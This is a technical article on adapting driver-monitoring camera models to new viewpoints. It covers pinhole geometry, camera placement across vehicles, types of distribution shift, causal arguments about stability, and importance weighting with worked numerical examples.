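# Domain adaptation for safety-critical vision when the camera or viewpoint changes

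## Camera setups, driver monitoring and the kinds of adaptation

Domain adaptation is a family of machine-learning methods for making a model work on data that differ from its training data. In computer vision, the camera is a common cause of the difference. For example, a network may learn to recognise distracted drivers in pictures taken from beside the instrument cluster, then receive pictures taken from near the rear-view mirror in the next car model. The drivers behave as before, but the pictures look quite different, and accuracy can fall sharply. *T-MASK* (Ponbagavathi, Peng and Roitberg, 2025) reports a driver-activity model whose accuracy fell from 78.6% on its training view to 17.3% on the farthest other view.

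The obvious way to handle different camera positions is to record and label a new data set for each one, but this is expensive. In *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird’s Eye View Segmentation*, a study of road-facing cameras, Klinghoffer, Philion and colleagues judge it unworkable for companies that want to run one network in many types of vehicle. Domain adaptation aims to achieve most of the same benefit with few or no new labels. When a model is used to detect that a driver has fallen asleep, it is also important to know when the adaptation has failed.

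### How a camera turns a scene into an image

Most work on camera geometry starts from the pinhole model, in which every ray of light reaches the image through a single point, the optical centre. OpenCV's *Camera Calibration*, part of the documentation of an open-source vision library, gives the model in two steps. The first converts a point $P_w$ from the coordinates of the world (for a cabin camera, the vehicle) into the camera's own coordinates:

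$$P_c = R\,P_w + t$$

Here $R$ is a rotation and $t$ a shift. Together they are the camera's *extrinsics*, and they fix its position and orientation relative to the vehicle. (The vector $t$ is not itself the camera's position in the car, which is an easy slip to make. That position is $-R^{\top}t$.) The second step projects $P_c = (X_c, Y_c, Z_c)$ onto the image, where $Z_c$ is depth, the distance in front of the camera along its viewing direction:

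$$u = f_x\,\frac{X_c}{Z_c} + c_x, \qquad v = f_y\,\frac{Y_c}{Z_c} + c_y$$

The focal lengths $f_x$ and $f_y$, in pixels, set the magnification. The principal point $(c_x, c_y)$ usually lies near the centre of the image. These four numbers and the lens distortion coefficients are the *intrinsics*. Barrel distortion reduces magnification towards the edge of the image, and pincushion distortion increases it. Intrinsics do not depend on the scene, but some depend on the size of the image. If an engineer halves the width and height of an image before feeding it to a network, the focal lengths and principal point also halve, while the distortion coefficients stay the same.

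To illustrate what happens when the setup changes, suppose a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels squarely faces a driver, with the driver's eyes 70 cm away and the headrest 100 cm away.

Turn this camera by 10 degrees about its optical centre, and whatever was in the middle of the picture shifts by about 176 pixels ($1000 \times \tan 10°$). The eyes and the headrest shift by the same amount. *Manual panorama stitching from multiple views*, an MIT textbook chapter, explains why depth drops out. All the points along one ray have coordinates $(dx, dy, d)$ for different depths $d$. A rotation leaves $d$ as a common factor of all three coordinates, and the division by depth then removes it. A single formula therefore relates the two pictures whatever the scene contains:

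$$\mathbf{x}' \simeq K R K^{-1}\,\mathbf{x}$$

Here the matrix $K$ contains the focal lengths and principal point, $R$ is now the rotation between the two views, and $\simeq$ means equal after division by the last coordinate. If this rotation is known, software can undo it by resampling the image, except for parts of the scene that have left the frame.

Moving the camera is harder to correct for. If it slides 10 cm sideways without turning, the eyes shift by 143 pixels but the headrest by only 100, since the shift is focal length times distance moved, divided by depth. Because of this effect, called parallax, no single two-dimensional map relates the old picture to the new one unless the scene is flat, and a face is not. The move also hides some surfaces behind the rim of the steering wheel and exposes others, such as the far side of the nose, that resampling cannot supply because the old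 camera never recorded them.

A different lens changes the scale of the image. For a given sensor, focal length is inversely proportional to the tangent of half the field of view, so replacing a 60-degree lens with a 90-degree one shrinks everything near the centre to about 58% of its former size. An eye 40 pixels wide becomes 23 pixels wide. The mapping between the two images doesn't depend on depth and is easy to invert, but inverting it doesn't recover the detail lost around the eyelid.

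### What a driver monitoring system infers, and from where

A driver monitoring system infers from in-cabin camera images whether the driver is attentive, drowsy or distracted. *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025), a review for the British vehicle standards agency, traces the technology from fatigue alerts based on lane position and steering to today's driver-facing infrared cameras, which work day and night. The review also describes using these systems to check that the driver of a partly self-driving car is still present, awake and able to take over. EU law has required basic distraction monitoring in new vehicle types since July 2024.

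A driver monitoring system estimates a few intermediate quantities from the image and uses them to decide whether to issue a warning. *Head pose* is the position and direction of the head. *Gaze region* is the part of the road or cabin the driver is looking at, such as the road ahead, a mirror or a phone in the lap. *Eye closure* is how far, how often and for how long the lids cover the eyes. *Activity* is what the driver is doing, such as drinking or typing. According to *Driver Monitoring Camera*, a page of Honda's owner's manual, the camera picks up the position and direction of the face as well as the eyes, mouth and posture.

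Time-based rules turn these quantities into alarms. The RVS-350, a retrofit unit described by Deans and colleagues, sounds a warning when the driver's eyes stay shut for more than two seconds, or for more than four to seven seconds if the driver was talking or moving a lot just before. To detect distraction, a system can look for one long glance away from the road or for a run of short ones, a pattern typical of phone use. Research on driver activities uses finer categories. Drive&Act, the public data set that Ponbagavathi and colleagues used for their figures, covers 34 secondary activities performed by 15 drivers.

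A poor camera view can affect more than warning chimes. Mazda's *Driver Monitoring Camera* warns that emergency lane keeping and the forward detection of the automatic braking system, which both use the camera, may not work normally when it has a poor view of the driver's face.

Manufacturers put the driver-monitoring camera in different places. Deans and colleagues report that it sits above the steering column in the DS 7 Crossback and in the instrument cluster in Ford's BlueCruise cars. The retrofit system Guardian has it on the dashboard. According to Tesla's *Cabin Camera*, the Model 3's camera is above the rear-view mirror. The Drive&Act dataset includes views from the ceiling and from the two A-pillars, the roof supports on either side of the windscreen.

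Ang and Burza (2026), in *Driver monitoring camera*, a patent of the supplier Continental, argue for mounting the camera on the steering column because drivers usually set the wheel so that their head is in the camera's field of view. In that position, however, the hands can get in the way. Mazda warns that the wheel, hands or arms can block the camera in a bend, and Kia's *Limitations of Forward Attention Warning* lists the driver's grip on the wheel as a cause of failure. A camera by the mirror should have a clearer view over the wheel, but it sees the eyelids from above, which can make it harder to tell a lowered gaze from a closing eye.

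Camera geometry also matters at inference. A network that estimates head pose from an image gives the pose in the camera's coordinates, but judging whether the driver is looking at the road requires it in the vehicle's coordinates. The system needs the camera's extrinsics to convert from one to the other. Ang and Burza's patent is about this conversion.

### Why the viewpoint differs from car to car

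The biggest differences come from the design of the vehicle. *Verification of Driver Status Monitoring Camera Position Using Virtual Knowledge-Based Engineering* (2023) describes the position of a dashboard camera as a trade-off between the camera's operating requirements and the car's, which engineers must settle again for each vehicle. A supplier that sells one monitoring system to several manufacturers will therefore encounter a range of camera positions and of cabin interiors behind the driver.

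Camera position also varies slightly between cars of the same model, because no factory mounts cameras perfectly. In *Keeping Accuracy in Motion* (2025), the supplier Smart Eye promotes software that keeps re-estimating the camera's pose, and lists wider mounting tolerances among the software's benefits.

The placement of retrofit cameras varies much more. The installer of an RVS-350 fixes it to the windscreen or dashboard with a suction cup, 60 to 90 cm from the driver's eyes and at an angle of up to 30 degrees. The range of distances alone can make a face appear one and a half times as large in one lorry as in another. Under Verizon Connect's dashcam installation guide, *Adjust a camera angle*, the installer keeps the bracket inside a marked area of the windscreen and then sets the angles by hand.

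The camera's viewpoint can also change within a single car. A camera on the steering column moves whenever the driver adjusts the wheel, and one in the mirror housing moves with the mirror. Because the mirror swivels about its own joint rather than the camera's optical centre, adjusting it both turns the camera and shifts it slightly. Smart Eye also cites vibration and drift over years of use. Klinghoffer and colleagues list similar causes for road-facing cameras: wear or damage, variation in installation, and different vehicle types.

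Smart Eye, which sells a remedy for camera misalignment, writes that even slight misalignment can noticeably reduce performance, but gives no figure. Klinghoffer and colleagues give one for a different task, drawing a map of the surroundings as seen from above. When they lowered the pitch of the camera by 10 degrees, the overlap between the predicted and the true map (intersection over union, or IoU) fell by 17%. A loose bracket would not normally tilt a camera that far, but a change of vehicle or a retrofit easily could.

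Differences between drivers also change the viewpoint, because the image of the face depends on where the head is relative to the camera. Kia warns that its system may fail if the driver is too tall or too short. These differences can partly help the engineer, since a training set with people of many heights and seat positions already contains some variation in viewpoint, though not enough to cover moving the camera from the steering column to the ceiling.

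### Source, target and what each kind of adaptation may use

*A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) defines a domain as a joint probability distribution $p(x, y)$ over inputs $x$ and labels $y$. In driver monitoring, $x$ is an image or a short clip and $y$ could be the gaze region. The *source camera* is the setup that supplied the labelled training data, and the *target camera* is the new setup on which the model must work. Usually more than the camera changes between them, because a new car also has a different seat, a different window line and perhaps different drivers.

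The names of the adaptation methods are confusing, and not all authors use them the same way. The methods differ in which images and labels each may use, and when.

| Setting | Source data | Target images | Target labels | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | None required; starts from the source-trained model | Yes | Yes | Before use |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Labelled images | Yes | No | Before use, in training on both sets |
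| Source-free adaptation | None; only the source-trained model | The whole set | No | Before use, over several passes |
| Test-time adaptation | None; only the source-trained model | As they arrive | No | During use |
| Domain generalisation | Labelled images | None | No | Not at all after source training |

*Supervised fine-tuning* continues training an existing model on labelled images from the target camera. It doesn't need the source images, but as Liang and colleagues note, it still needs some target labels. Labelling gaze regions means recording people as they look at known places on request, or paying annotators to judge where people are looking.

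*Unsupervised domain adaptation* trains on labelled source images and unlabelled target images together, so a manufacturer would need a prototype with the new camera and some hours of video of people driving it, but no annotation. Both sets of images have to be available at the same time, which can be an obstacle. Liang and colleagues point to privacy, with medical data as their example, and video of recognisable drivers raises a similar concern.

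*Source-free adaptation* uses a model trained on the source data but does not need the data itself. It processes the full set of unlabelled target images, usually many times, before making its final predictions. The survey *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) calls this "source-data-free" and uses "source-fully-free" for cases where no source-trained model is available either.

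*Test-time adaptation* takes place in the car. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) defines it as training on source data only, then adjusting the model, or the representation of the incoming image, while making predictions. Liang and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include source-free adaptation. They use *online* test-time adaptation for the narrower case, in which the model processes each small batch of images once and keeps what it learned from earlier batches. The difference matters in practice because engineers can examine a source-free model before they release it, whereas a model that updates itself on the road has changed since it was last tested.

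One variant of test-time adaptation, called test-time training, requires the developer to add a second, label-free task during source training so that the model can keep training on that task later. Another, fully test-time adaptation, takes any source-trained model as it is. *When Test-Time Adaptation Meets Self-Supervised Models* (2025) also distinguishes a target that stays the same from one that keeps changing. A retrofit camera that nobody touches is close to the first case, while a steering-column camera in a car that two people share is closer to the second.

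*Domain generalisation* uses no target data. The developer trains the model on one or more source cameras, tries to make it robust to changes in viewpoint, and installs it. *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?* (2025) treats this as equivalent to "source-only" training. While a new car exists only as drawings, this is the only option in the table, because there are no target images to adapt to. Ponbagavathi and colleagues measured the fall from 78.6% to 17.3% in this setting, training on the mirror view and testing on the others without any adaptation.

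A score like 17.3% is therefore a baseline for judging methods that do use target images. For an upper bound, researchers often train a model on fully labelled images from the target camera. Klinghoffer and colleagues call this model the "oracle" and use its score as the upper bound for each camera position. The bound varies with position. One of their two oracle models did poorly at negative pitch angles even though it had trained on those views, so part of the drop in score on a new camera may come from the position itself, and adaptation should not be expected to recover that part.

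## Is a camera change a covariate shift?

A method that adapts to a new camera without new labels must assume something about how images relate to labels there, because unlabelled images alone can't determine this. The usual assumption is *covariate shift*, which means that the images change but the correct label for any given image stays the same. Whether this holds for a moved camera depends largely on how much of the image the model receives. The assumption is often false when the model receives a tight crop of the face, and true but of little use when it receives the whole frame.

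### Covariate, label and conditional shift

There are two ways to factor the joint distribution of images $x$ and labels $y$:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

Write $p_s$ for the source and $p_t$ for the target. Under covariate shift the distribution of images changes, while the probability of each label given the image does not:

$$p_s(x)\neq p_t(x), \qquad p_s(y\mid x)=p_t(y\mid x)$$

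The term "covariate shift" goes back to Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Suppose a manufacturer starts selling a car, with its camera unchanged, in a sunnier country. Pictures of drivers in sunglasses become more common, but the correct label for any given picture, such as "facing the road", stays the same. Shimodaira showed that ordinary maximum-likelihood training remains the best choice here, given enough data and a model that can represent the true relation between $x$ and $y$. With limited data it can still go wrong, because the model may fit well only where source images are common, and the target may consist mostly of images that were rare in the source (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, 2012).

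Under *label shift* the frequencies of the labels change, while the appearance of each class stays the same:

$$p_s(y)\neq p_t(y), \qquad p_s(x\mid y)=p_t(x\mid y)$$

Staged recordings are the obvious example, because volunteers who act out distraction on request produce far more of it than ordinary driving does. If the two sets of frequencies are known, Bayes' rule gives the correction. The odds that a driver is distracted, as estimated from the source data, need multiplying by

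$$\frac{p_t(\text{distracted})\,/\,p_t(\text{attentive})}{p_s(\text{distracted})\,/\,p_s(\text{attentive})}$$

If distraction makes up half of the staged data and 5% of real driving, the factor is 1/19. A picture that the model scores as 90% likely to show distraction then has a 32% chance of showing it.

Amos Storkey notes in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) that practitioners often skip this correction, and that skipping it is implicitly a decision about how bad each kind of error is. In the example, leaving the warning threshold at 50% treats a missed distraction as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A manufacturer might well want such a ratio, but it should choose it deliberately.

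The correction also works only if distraction looks the same in both settings. A volunteer in a parked car may turn further and for longer than a driver glancing at a phone. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) calls a change in how a condition appears *manifestation shift*, and reweighting the classes doesn't correct it.

Mistaking label shift for a change in the images can lead to a correction that makes a classifier less accurate. Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, give an example with a single measurement per case. Two equally common classes centre on −2 and 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and a classifier separates them at zero. If the lower class grows to seven-eighths of the data, the classifier still gets about 98% of each class right. But the average measurement has moved to −1.5, and a method that corrects this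 by adding 1.5 to every measurement re-centres the lower class on −0.5, which puts about 31% of that class on the wrong side of zero.

Under *conditional shift* the same picture means something different in the target:

$$p_s(y\mid x)\neq p_t(y\mid x)$$

Label shift can also change this probability for ambiguous pictures, as in the fall from 90% to 32%, but adjusting for the class frequencies corrects that change. A camera move can produce conditional shift that no such adjustment can correct.

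### The image as a function of scene and camera

The picture depends on both the cabin and the camera, so it helps to write it as

$$x = g(s, c)$$

Here $s$ is the scene, meaning everything physically present (the driver's head and eyes, the hands, a phone, the light), and $c$ is the camera's intrinsics and extrinsics. The label depends on the scene alone: a driver is or isn't looking at the road, wherever the camera happens to be. The probability of a label given a picture *and* the camera that took it is then

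$$p(y\mid x,c)=\int p(y\mid s)\,p(s\mid x,c)\,ds$$

The term $p(s\mid x,c)$ gives weight to the scenes that camera $c$ would record as picture $x$. A different camera would record a different set of scenes as the same picture, and those scenes may have different labels.

As long as drivers behave as before, $p(y\mid x,c)$ is one fixed function, the same in every car. But a model that receives only the picture has no $c$ to work with. When all the training data come from the source camera $c_s$, the model learns $p(y\mid x,c_s)$, and on the target camera $c_t$ it needs $p(y\mid x,c_t)$. Pooling several cameras doesn't fully remove the problem. What the model learns in that case is an average,

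$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_c p(y\mid x,c)\,p(c\mid x)$$

which changes whenever the mix of cameras changes.

Storkey calls this *domain shift* and separates it from covariate shift. He assumes that the label depends on a quantity nobody observes directly, and that the map from that quantity to the recorded data changes. His example is gamma correction, the brightness curve that a camera applies to its pixels. If two cameras photograph a similar scene, software can estimate the difference between their curves without labels by matching the overall distribution of brightness. This works because the unknown map is a curve with only one parameter. A change of viewpoint also brings parallax and hidden surfaces, so there is much more to estimate.

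Medical imaging has the same problem with scanners, and its literature is inconsistent about the name. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) gives differences between scanners as a common source of covariate shift. *Causality matters in medical imaging* puts them in a separate category, *acquisition shift*. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes acquisition shift as a change in the map from a hidden state to the image, yet also lists different devices as a common cause of covariate shift. Using the terms loosely probably does little harm when a new scanner only alters the contrast, because an image of a tumour seldom becomes an image of healthy tissue. It can do more harm when the viewpoint changes, because a new viewpoint can swap the correct labels of two images.

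### One face crop, two labels

Many driver-monitoring models first find the face and then discard the rest of the frame. Suppose the driver's left door mirror is 40 degrees to the left of straight ahead and the rear-view mirror 40 degrees to the right, and suppose the driver turns the whole head to look at things. One camera sits straight ahead of the driver and another sits at the rear-view mirror. The crop shows the angle between the face and the lens:

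| The driver looks at | Angle to the lens, camera straight ahead | Angle to the lens, camera at the mirror |
|---|---|---|
| Left door mirror | 40° left | 80° left |
| Road | 0° (frontal) | 40° left |
| Rear-view mirror | 40° right | 0° (frontal) |

A frontal face crop is labeled "looking at the road" if the camera is straight ahead of the driver, but "looking at the mirror" if the camera is at the mirror. Because the same crop has a different label under each camera, the covariate shift assumption does not hold.

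A model trained on the camera straight ahead would make dangerous errors on crops from the mirror camera. While the driver watched the road, it would detect a long look at the left door mirror and presumably trigger a warning. If the driver kept looking at the rear-view mirror, it would classify them as attentive. Real mirror checks typically last under a second, according to *Driver Gaze Zone Estimation using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), so an engineer who saw minutes of continuous mirror-watching in the logs would have reason to suspect a fault even without labels.

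Real crops are not quite as ambiguous as those in the table. In *Driver Glance Classification In-the-wild*, Banerjee, Joshi and colleagues (2020) trained a single network on labelled face and eye crops from two data sets, one recorded during highway driving and the other in a parked car with a wide-angle camera under the rear-view mirror. The network's area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, was 0.956 on the highway data and 0.882 on the parked-car data. A network trained only on the highway data scored 0.966 on that data. If identical crops had often carried conflicting labels, no single network could have done so well on both data sets. The crops must have contained some trace of the camera, perhaps lens distortion or the look of a face seen from above. This doesn't help a developer who has labels from only one camera, because a model can't learn from them what the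 traces of a second camera mean.

How badly the covariate shift assumption fails also depends on the label. Eye closure doesn't depend on the viewpoint, so a crop of the eyes should mean much the same on both cameras, although lowered eyes seen from above are an exception. Drinking from a bottle is similar. Gaze region is the worst case because it is a direction, and the crop shows direction only relative to the camera.

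### The whole frame

The contradiction disappears if the model receives the whole frame. A driver facing the camera straight ahead has a headrest and a rear window behind them, while a driver facing the mirror camera has a side window behind them. The background therefore identifies the camera, so $p(y\mid x)$ equals $p(y\mid x,c)$, which is stable.

*What Do You See in Vehicle?* (2024) divides the cabin into nine gaze zones, such as the handbrake and the central screen, and compares a network that receives only a normalised picture of the face with one that also receives the original image. The network given both had higher average precision. This makes sense, since what a driver is looking at depends on where the head is as well as which way it points.

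But the background that removes the contradiction also makes every target image unlike every source image. If a model is trained on images from a camera straight ahead, none of its training images show the side window behind the face. It has learned $p(y\mid x)$ on one set of images and must now apply it to another set, for which it has no labels. Giving a crop-based model the camera's position as an extra input has the same problem. With one source camera, that input never varies in training, so the model cannot learn its effect.

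As the crop gets narrower, images from the two cameras begin to match, but some of the matching images have conflicting labels. Widening the crop toward the full frame removes these conflicts only because the images no longer match.

### An assumption that rules nothing out

Siry, Hémadou and colleagues (2021), in *On the inductive biases of deep domain adaptation*, argue that covariate shift is often meaningless in deep-learning work on images. Their example is a standard benchmark that goes from photographs of house numbers to scans of handwritten digits. Covariate shift requires the probability of a label given an image to be the same in both data sets, but no image belongs to both. The probability of a label given a handwritten digit is undefined in the house-number set, so the requirement constrains nothing.

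In the cabin, a labelling of the new camera's pictures that swaps "road" and "mirror" would satisfy covariate shift as well as the correct labelling does. Both agree with all the source labels, because they apply only to the new camera's pictures. The assumption alone gives no reason to prefer the correct one.

Models work on new frames from the same camera, even though no two frames are identical pixel for pixel, because new frames closely resemble labelled ones and similar frames usually have the same label. After a camera move, the most similar source frame may well have the wrong label, as the frontal crop does. An adaptation method therefore needs a measure of similarity under which frames of the same behaviour from different cameras are close together.

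Defenders of the assumption give roughly this reply. As Siry and colleagues describe it, practical methods pass each image through a feature extractor $\Psi$, a network that turns it into a shorter list of numbers $z=\Psi(x)$, in which source and target may overlap even though the raw images do not. Covariate shift could then hold for $z$ and have definite content: $p_s(y\mid z)=p_t(y\mid z)$ for values of $z$ that occur on both cameras. The driver's head position and gaze direction relative to the vehicle would be a good $z$, because drivers look at the same places whichever camera is used, and a given gaze direction from a given head position lands on the same part of the cabin.

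The difficulty is to find such features without target labels. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, show that covariate shift can hold for the images and fail for the features. Several images with different labels may share one value of $z$. The probability of a label given $z$ is then an average over those images,

$$p_t(y\mid z)=\frac{\int_{\Psi(x)=z} p(y\mid x)\,p_t(x)\,dx}{\int_{\Psi(x)=z} p_t(x)\,dx}$$

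and this average depends on how common each image is, which differs between source and target. Equality holds in general only if $\Psi$ is invertible, that is, if it discards nothing. But discarding what distinguishes the cameras is the reason for using $\Psi$ in the first place.

Their counterexample places data points in a square. The source occupies the upper-left and lower-right quarters, the target occupies the other two, and the label depends only on whether a point is in the upper or lower half. Each coordinate by itself has the same distribution in source and target. Each also predicts the source labels perfectly, because the upper source points are all on the left and the lower ones are all on the right. On the target, a classifier that uses the vertical coordinate is always right and one that uses the horizontal coordinate is always wrong. The labelled source data and unlabelled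 target data provide no way to tell which classifier is the right one.

A close equivalent in the cabin is a driver who looks only at the road or the rear-view mirror, half the time each. A model could use either of two features: whether the face points at the lens, or whether it points the same way as the seat. With a camera straight ahead of the driver, the two features always agree and both predict "road" perfectly, but with a camera at the mirror they always disagree. Each feature is true half the time on both cameras, so the unlabelled images give no reason to prefer the seat feature.

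If drivers look at the road 90% of the time instead, the unlabelled pictures do help distinguish the two features. "Points at the lens" is true of 90% of source pictures but only 10% of target pictures, while "points the same way as the seat" is true of 90% in both. This comparison depends on there being no label shift. If the source set is staged with equal numbers of road and mirror glances, both features change by 40 percentage points between source and target, so the comparison no longer distinguishes them.

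*A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) tabulates seven hardness results, which prove that adaptation is impossible under stated conditions or establish how much data it would need. Five include covariate shift among their conditions, and a sixth includes a relaxed version. So an adaptation method needs some further assumption even where covariate shift holds.

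### Labels in camera coordinates

Covariate shift becomes a reasonable assumption for a cropped face if the label is an angle relative to the camera instead of a region of the vehicle. The label then depends on the camera in the same way as the picture does, so the two no longer conflict. In the table above, for example, a frontal crop corresponds to 0 degrees on both cameras.

The covariate shift assumption is also partly meaningful here, because the two sets of crops partly overlap. The camera straight ahead supplies faces between 40 degrees left and 40 degrees right, and the mirror camera requires faces between 80 degrees left and frontal, so only the range from 40 to 80 degrees left is new.

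For the covariate shift assumption to hold, head angles labelled "relative to the camera" need to be relative to the line of sight, the line from the lens to the face. A crop shows the head's angle to this line. If the face is 20 degrees away from the centre of the picture, the line is 20 degrees away from the direction the camera points. Two crops can therefore look alike while the heads have different angles to the camera's axes.

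The system still has to turn the angle into a region of the vehicle, which requires the camera's extrinsics. Classifying images directly into regions is simpler than intersecting a gaze direction with a three-dimensional model of the car, as Banerjee and colleagues note, but it builds the source camera's position into what the network learns.

### A phone behind the steering wheel

Changing the features or the coordinates doesn't help when the new camera fails to record the evidence. Suppose a ceiling camera has a clear view of a phone in the driver's lap, and from the instrument cluster the rim of the wheel hides it. Two scenes that looked different from the ceiling, one with a phone and one without, now produce the same picture. No classifier can separate them, whatever its training. The lowest error that any classifier can reach on camera $c$ is

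$$1-\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_y\, p(y\mid x,c)\right]$$

and it rises when the camera merges scenes with different labels.

Suppose the driver has a hand low behind the wheel in 5% of moments, and holds a phone in 40% of those. If the ceiling camera always shows the phone, these moments add nothing to its lowest possible error. From the cluster camera, the most accurate classifier always answers "no phone" in these moments. It is wrong in only 2% of all moments, but it misses every hidden phone. A classifier that always warns there catches every hidden phone but gives a false alarm in 3% of all moments. Adaptation can only choose between these outcomes or mix them. More information would have to come from another source, such as a second camera or the pattern of the driver's glances over time.

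The loss can also go unnoticed. If annotators label the target video by watching the same cluster camera, they can't see the phone either and will mark those moments as attentive. The model's predictions then match these labels, so its measured error stays low. *Causality matters in medical imaging* treats changes in the annotators and their labeling rules as *annotation shift*. Here the camera alone could change the labels, even with the same annotators and rules.

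### Causes, effects and when to expect stability

In Schölkopf and colleagues' general account, whether $p(y\mid x)$ should be stable depends on whether $x$ causes $y$ or $y$ causes $x$. They write an effect as $E=\varphi(C,N)$, where $C$ is the cause, $N$ is independent noise and $\varphi$ is the mechanism. They assume that the mechanism is independent of how common each cause is, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. In one of their examples, a model predicts how cells splice genes. The splicing machinery is plausibly much the same across species, although their genomes differ.

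When a model predicts an effect from its cause, $p(y\mid x)$ is the causal mechanism and should stay the same when the distribution of inputs changes, which is covariate shift. If it instead predicts a cause from its effect, the mechanism is $p(x\mid y)$. In handwritten digit recognition, for example, a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. By Bayes' rule, $p(y\mid x)$ then depends on both $p(x\mid y)$ and the frequency of each label, so a change in either can alter it.

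Driver monitoring is mostly like the digits. The driver decides to check the mirror, the head turns, and the camera records it. The mechanism has two parts, the driver's behaviour and the optics:

$$p(x\mid y,c)=\int p(x\mid s,c)\,p(s\mid y)\,ds$$

A new camera changes the optics, $p(x\mid s,c)$, but not the behaviour. On this account, there is no general reason to expect covariate shift. Label shift does not fit either, because the appearance of each class has changed. The account instead suggests that engineers measure the change, which is ordinary geometry, and partly correct for it.

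It also gives some support to methods that use unlabelled images. Schölkopf and colleagues argue that when the input is the cause, its distribution contains no information about $p(y\mid x)$, so unlabelled inputs don't help to estimate it. When the input is the effect, the two are linked. For example, pictures of drivers may fall into clusters because drivers look at only a few places, and a method can use these clusters if each has a single label. But estimating how common each label is from unlabelled inputs alone requires that no two sets of label frequencies produce the same distribution of inputs. This condition fails for the hidden phone, because the pictures are the same however often the driver holds one.

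Their paper presents these as plausible arguments, not theorems, and covers only two variables with no hidden common cause. Retrofitting cameras to a fleet of lorries could easily violate that last condition, since vehicle type affects both camera position and drivers' habits.

The causal direction also depends on how a data set gets its labels. If volunteers follow instructions about where to look and the instruction serves as the label, the label comes before the picture. For both the highway and the parked-car data, Banerjee and colleagues used labels that evaluators assigned afterwards from the video, so the picture caused the label. An evaluator should judge a given picture consistently, which favours covariate shift. But evaluators who watch the whole frame can see where the camera is and allow for it, while a model that receives only the face crop lacks that information.

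## Reweighting the training data, and why it needs overlap

Importance weighting is the classical correction for covariate shift. It keeps the source images and their labels but weights each image according to how common such images are on the target camera. This works when the target is a different mix of the same kinds of image. A moved camera usually produces kinds of image that the source set doesn't contain, so there are no matching source images to reweight. Several theorems about what no adaptation method can guarantee also rely on this lack of overlap.

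### Deriving the weights

Let $\ell(h(x),y)$ be 1 if classifier $h$ gets image $x$ wrong and 0 otherwise. The target error is the average of this loss over target images:

$$R_t(h)=\int p_t(x)\sum_y p_t(y\mid x)\,\ell(h(x),y)\,dx$$

Under covariate shift, $p_t(y\mid x)$ equals $p_s(y\mid x)$, which the source labels reveal. Substituting it, then multiplying and dividing by $p_s(x)$, gives

$$R_t(h)=\int p_s(x)\,\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}\sum_y p_s(y\mid x)\,\ell(h(x),y)\,dx=\mathbb{E}_s\big[w(x)\,\ell(h(x),y)\big]$$

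So the target error equals the source error with each example weighted by the *density ratio* $w(x)=p_t(x)/p_s(x)$, which is how many times more likely the image is in the target than in the source. The division is valid only if $p_s(x)$ is above zero wherever $p_t(x)$ is. This condition, called *overlap*, means that every kind of input found in the target also occurs in the source.

In the earlier example of a car sold in a sunnier country, suppose sunglasses appear in 20% of pictures instead of 5%. Each picture with sunglasses gets a weight of 0.20/0.05, or 4, and every other picture gets a weight of 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. If a model errs on 30% of pictures with sunglasses and 4% of the rest, its source error is 5.3%. The weighted average of its errors on the source pictures is 9.2%, which is its true error in the new country. Training on the weighted loss puts more emphasis on reducing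 errors on pictures with sunglasses.

### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

Nobody can write down the probability density of pictures of drivers. The ratio of two densities is easier to get, because an ordinary classifier can estimate it:

1. Pool $n_s$ source images and $n_t$ target images, and label each one only by the camera that took it.
2. Train a classifier to output $c(x)$, the probability that image $x$ came from the target camera.
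3. Convert this probability into a weight for each source image:

$$w(x)=\frac{n_s}{n_t}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}$$

The formula follows from Bayes' rule and doesn't require knowing what the driver was doing. In the pooled set, the odds that an image came from the target camera are $n_t\,p_t(x)$ to $n_s\,p_s(x)$, so multiplying the odds by $n_s/n_t$ gives the density ratio $p_t(x)/p_s(x)$.

With 100,000 source and 20,000 target images, a source image that the classifier rates as equally likely to come from either camera ($c(x)=0.5$) gets a weight of 5. At $c(x)=0.99$ the weight is 495, and at 0.999 it is 4,995. Neural networks are often overconfident, so the difference between 0.99 and 0.999 may mean very little, yet it changes the weight tenfold. A network can also memorise which images came from which camera, which drives $c(x)$ towards zero for every source image it trained on. Engineers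 therefore need to compute each weight with a classifier that did not train on that image.

### How fast the useful data shrink

Unequal weights waste data. The usual measure of the waste is the *effective sample size*, roughly the number of equally weighted images that would give an equally precise estimate:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\approx\frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_s[w^2]}$$

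The approximation uses the fact that density ratios average 1 over the source. Equal weights give $n_{\text{eff}}=n$, and if a single image has all the weight, $n_{\text{eff}}=1$.

Suppose one feature is normally distributed with unit variance on both cameras, with mean 0 on the source and mean $d$ on the target. The density ratio is then $w(x)=e^{dx-d^2/2}$. Its mean square on the source is $e^{-d^2}\,\mathbb{E}_s[e^{2dx}]=e^{-d^2}e^{2d^2}=e^{d^2}$, so $n$ source examples have an effective sample size of about $n\,e^{-d^2}$.

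| Distance $d$ between the means | Best possible accuracy at telling source from target | Effective sample size from 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 56% | 91,000 |
| 1 | 69% | 37,000 |
| 2 | 84% | 1,800 |
| 3 | 93% | 12 |

The accuracies assume equal numbers of source and target images. At $d=3$, the two curves still overlap everywhere and a classifier mistakes source for target, or the reverse, 7% of the time. But after reweighting, 100,000 labelled images have an effective sample size of about 12.

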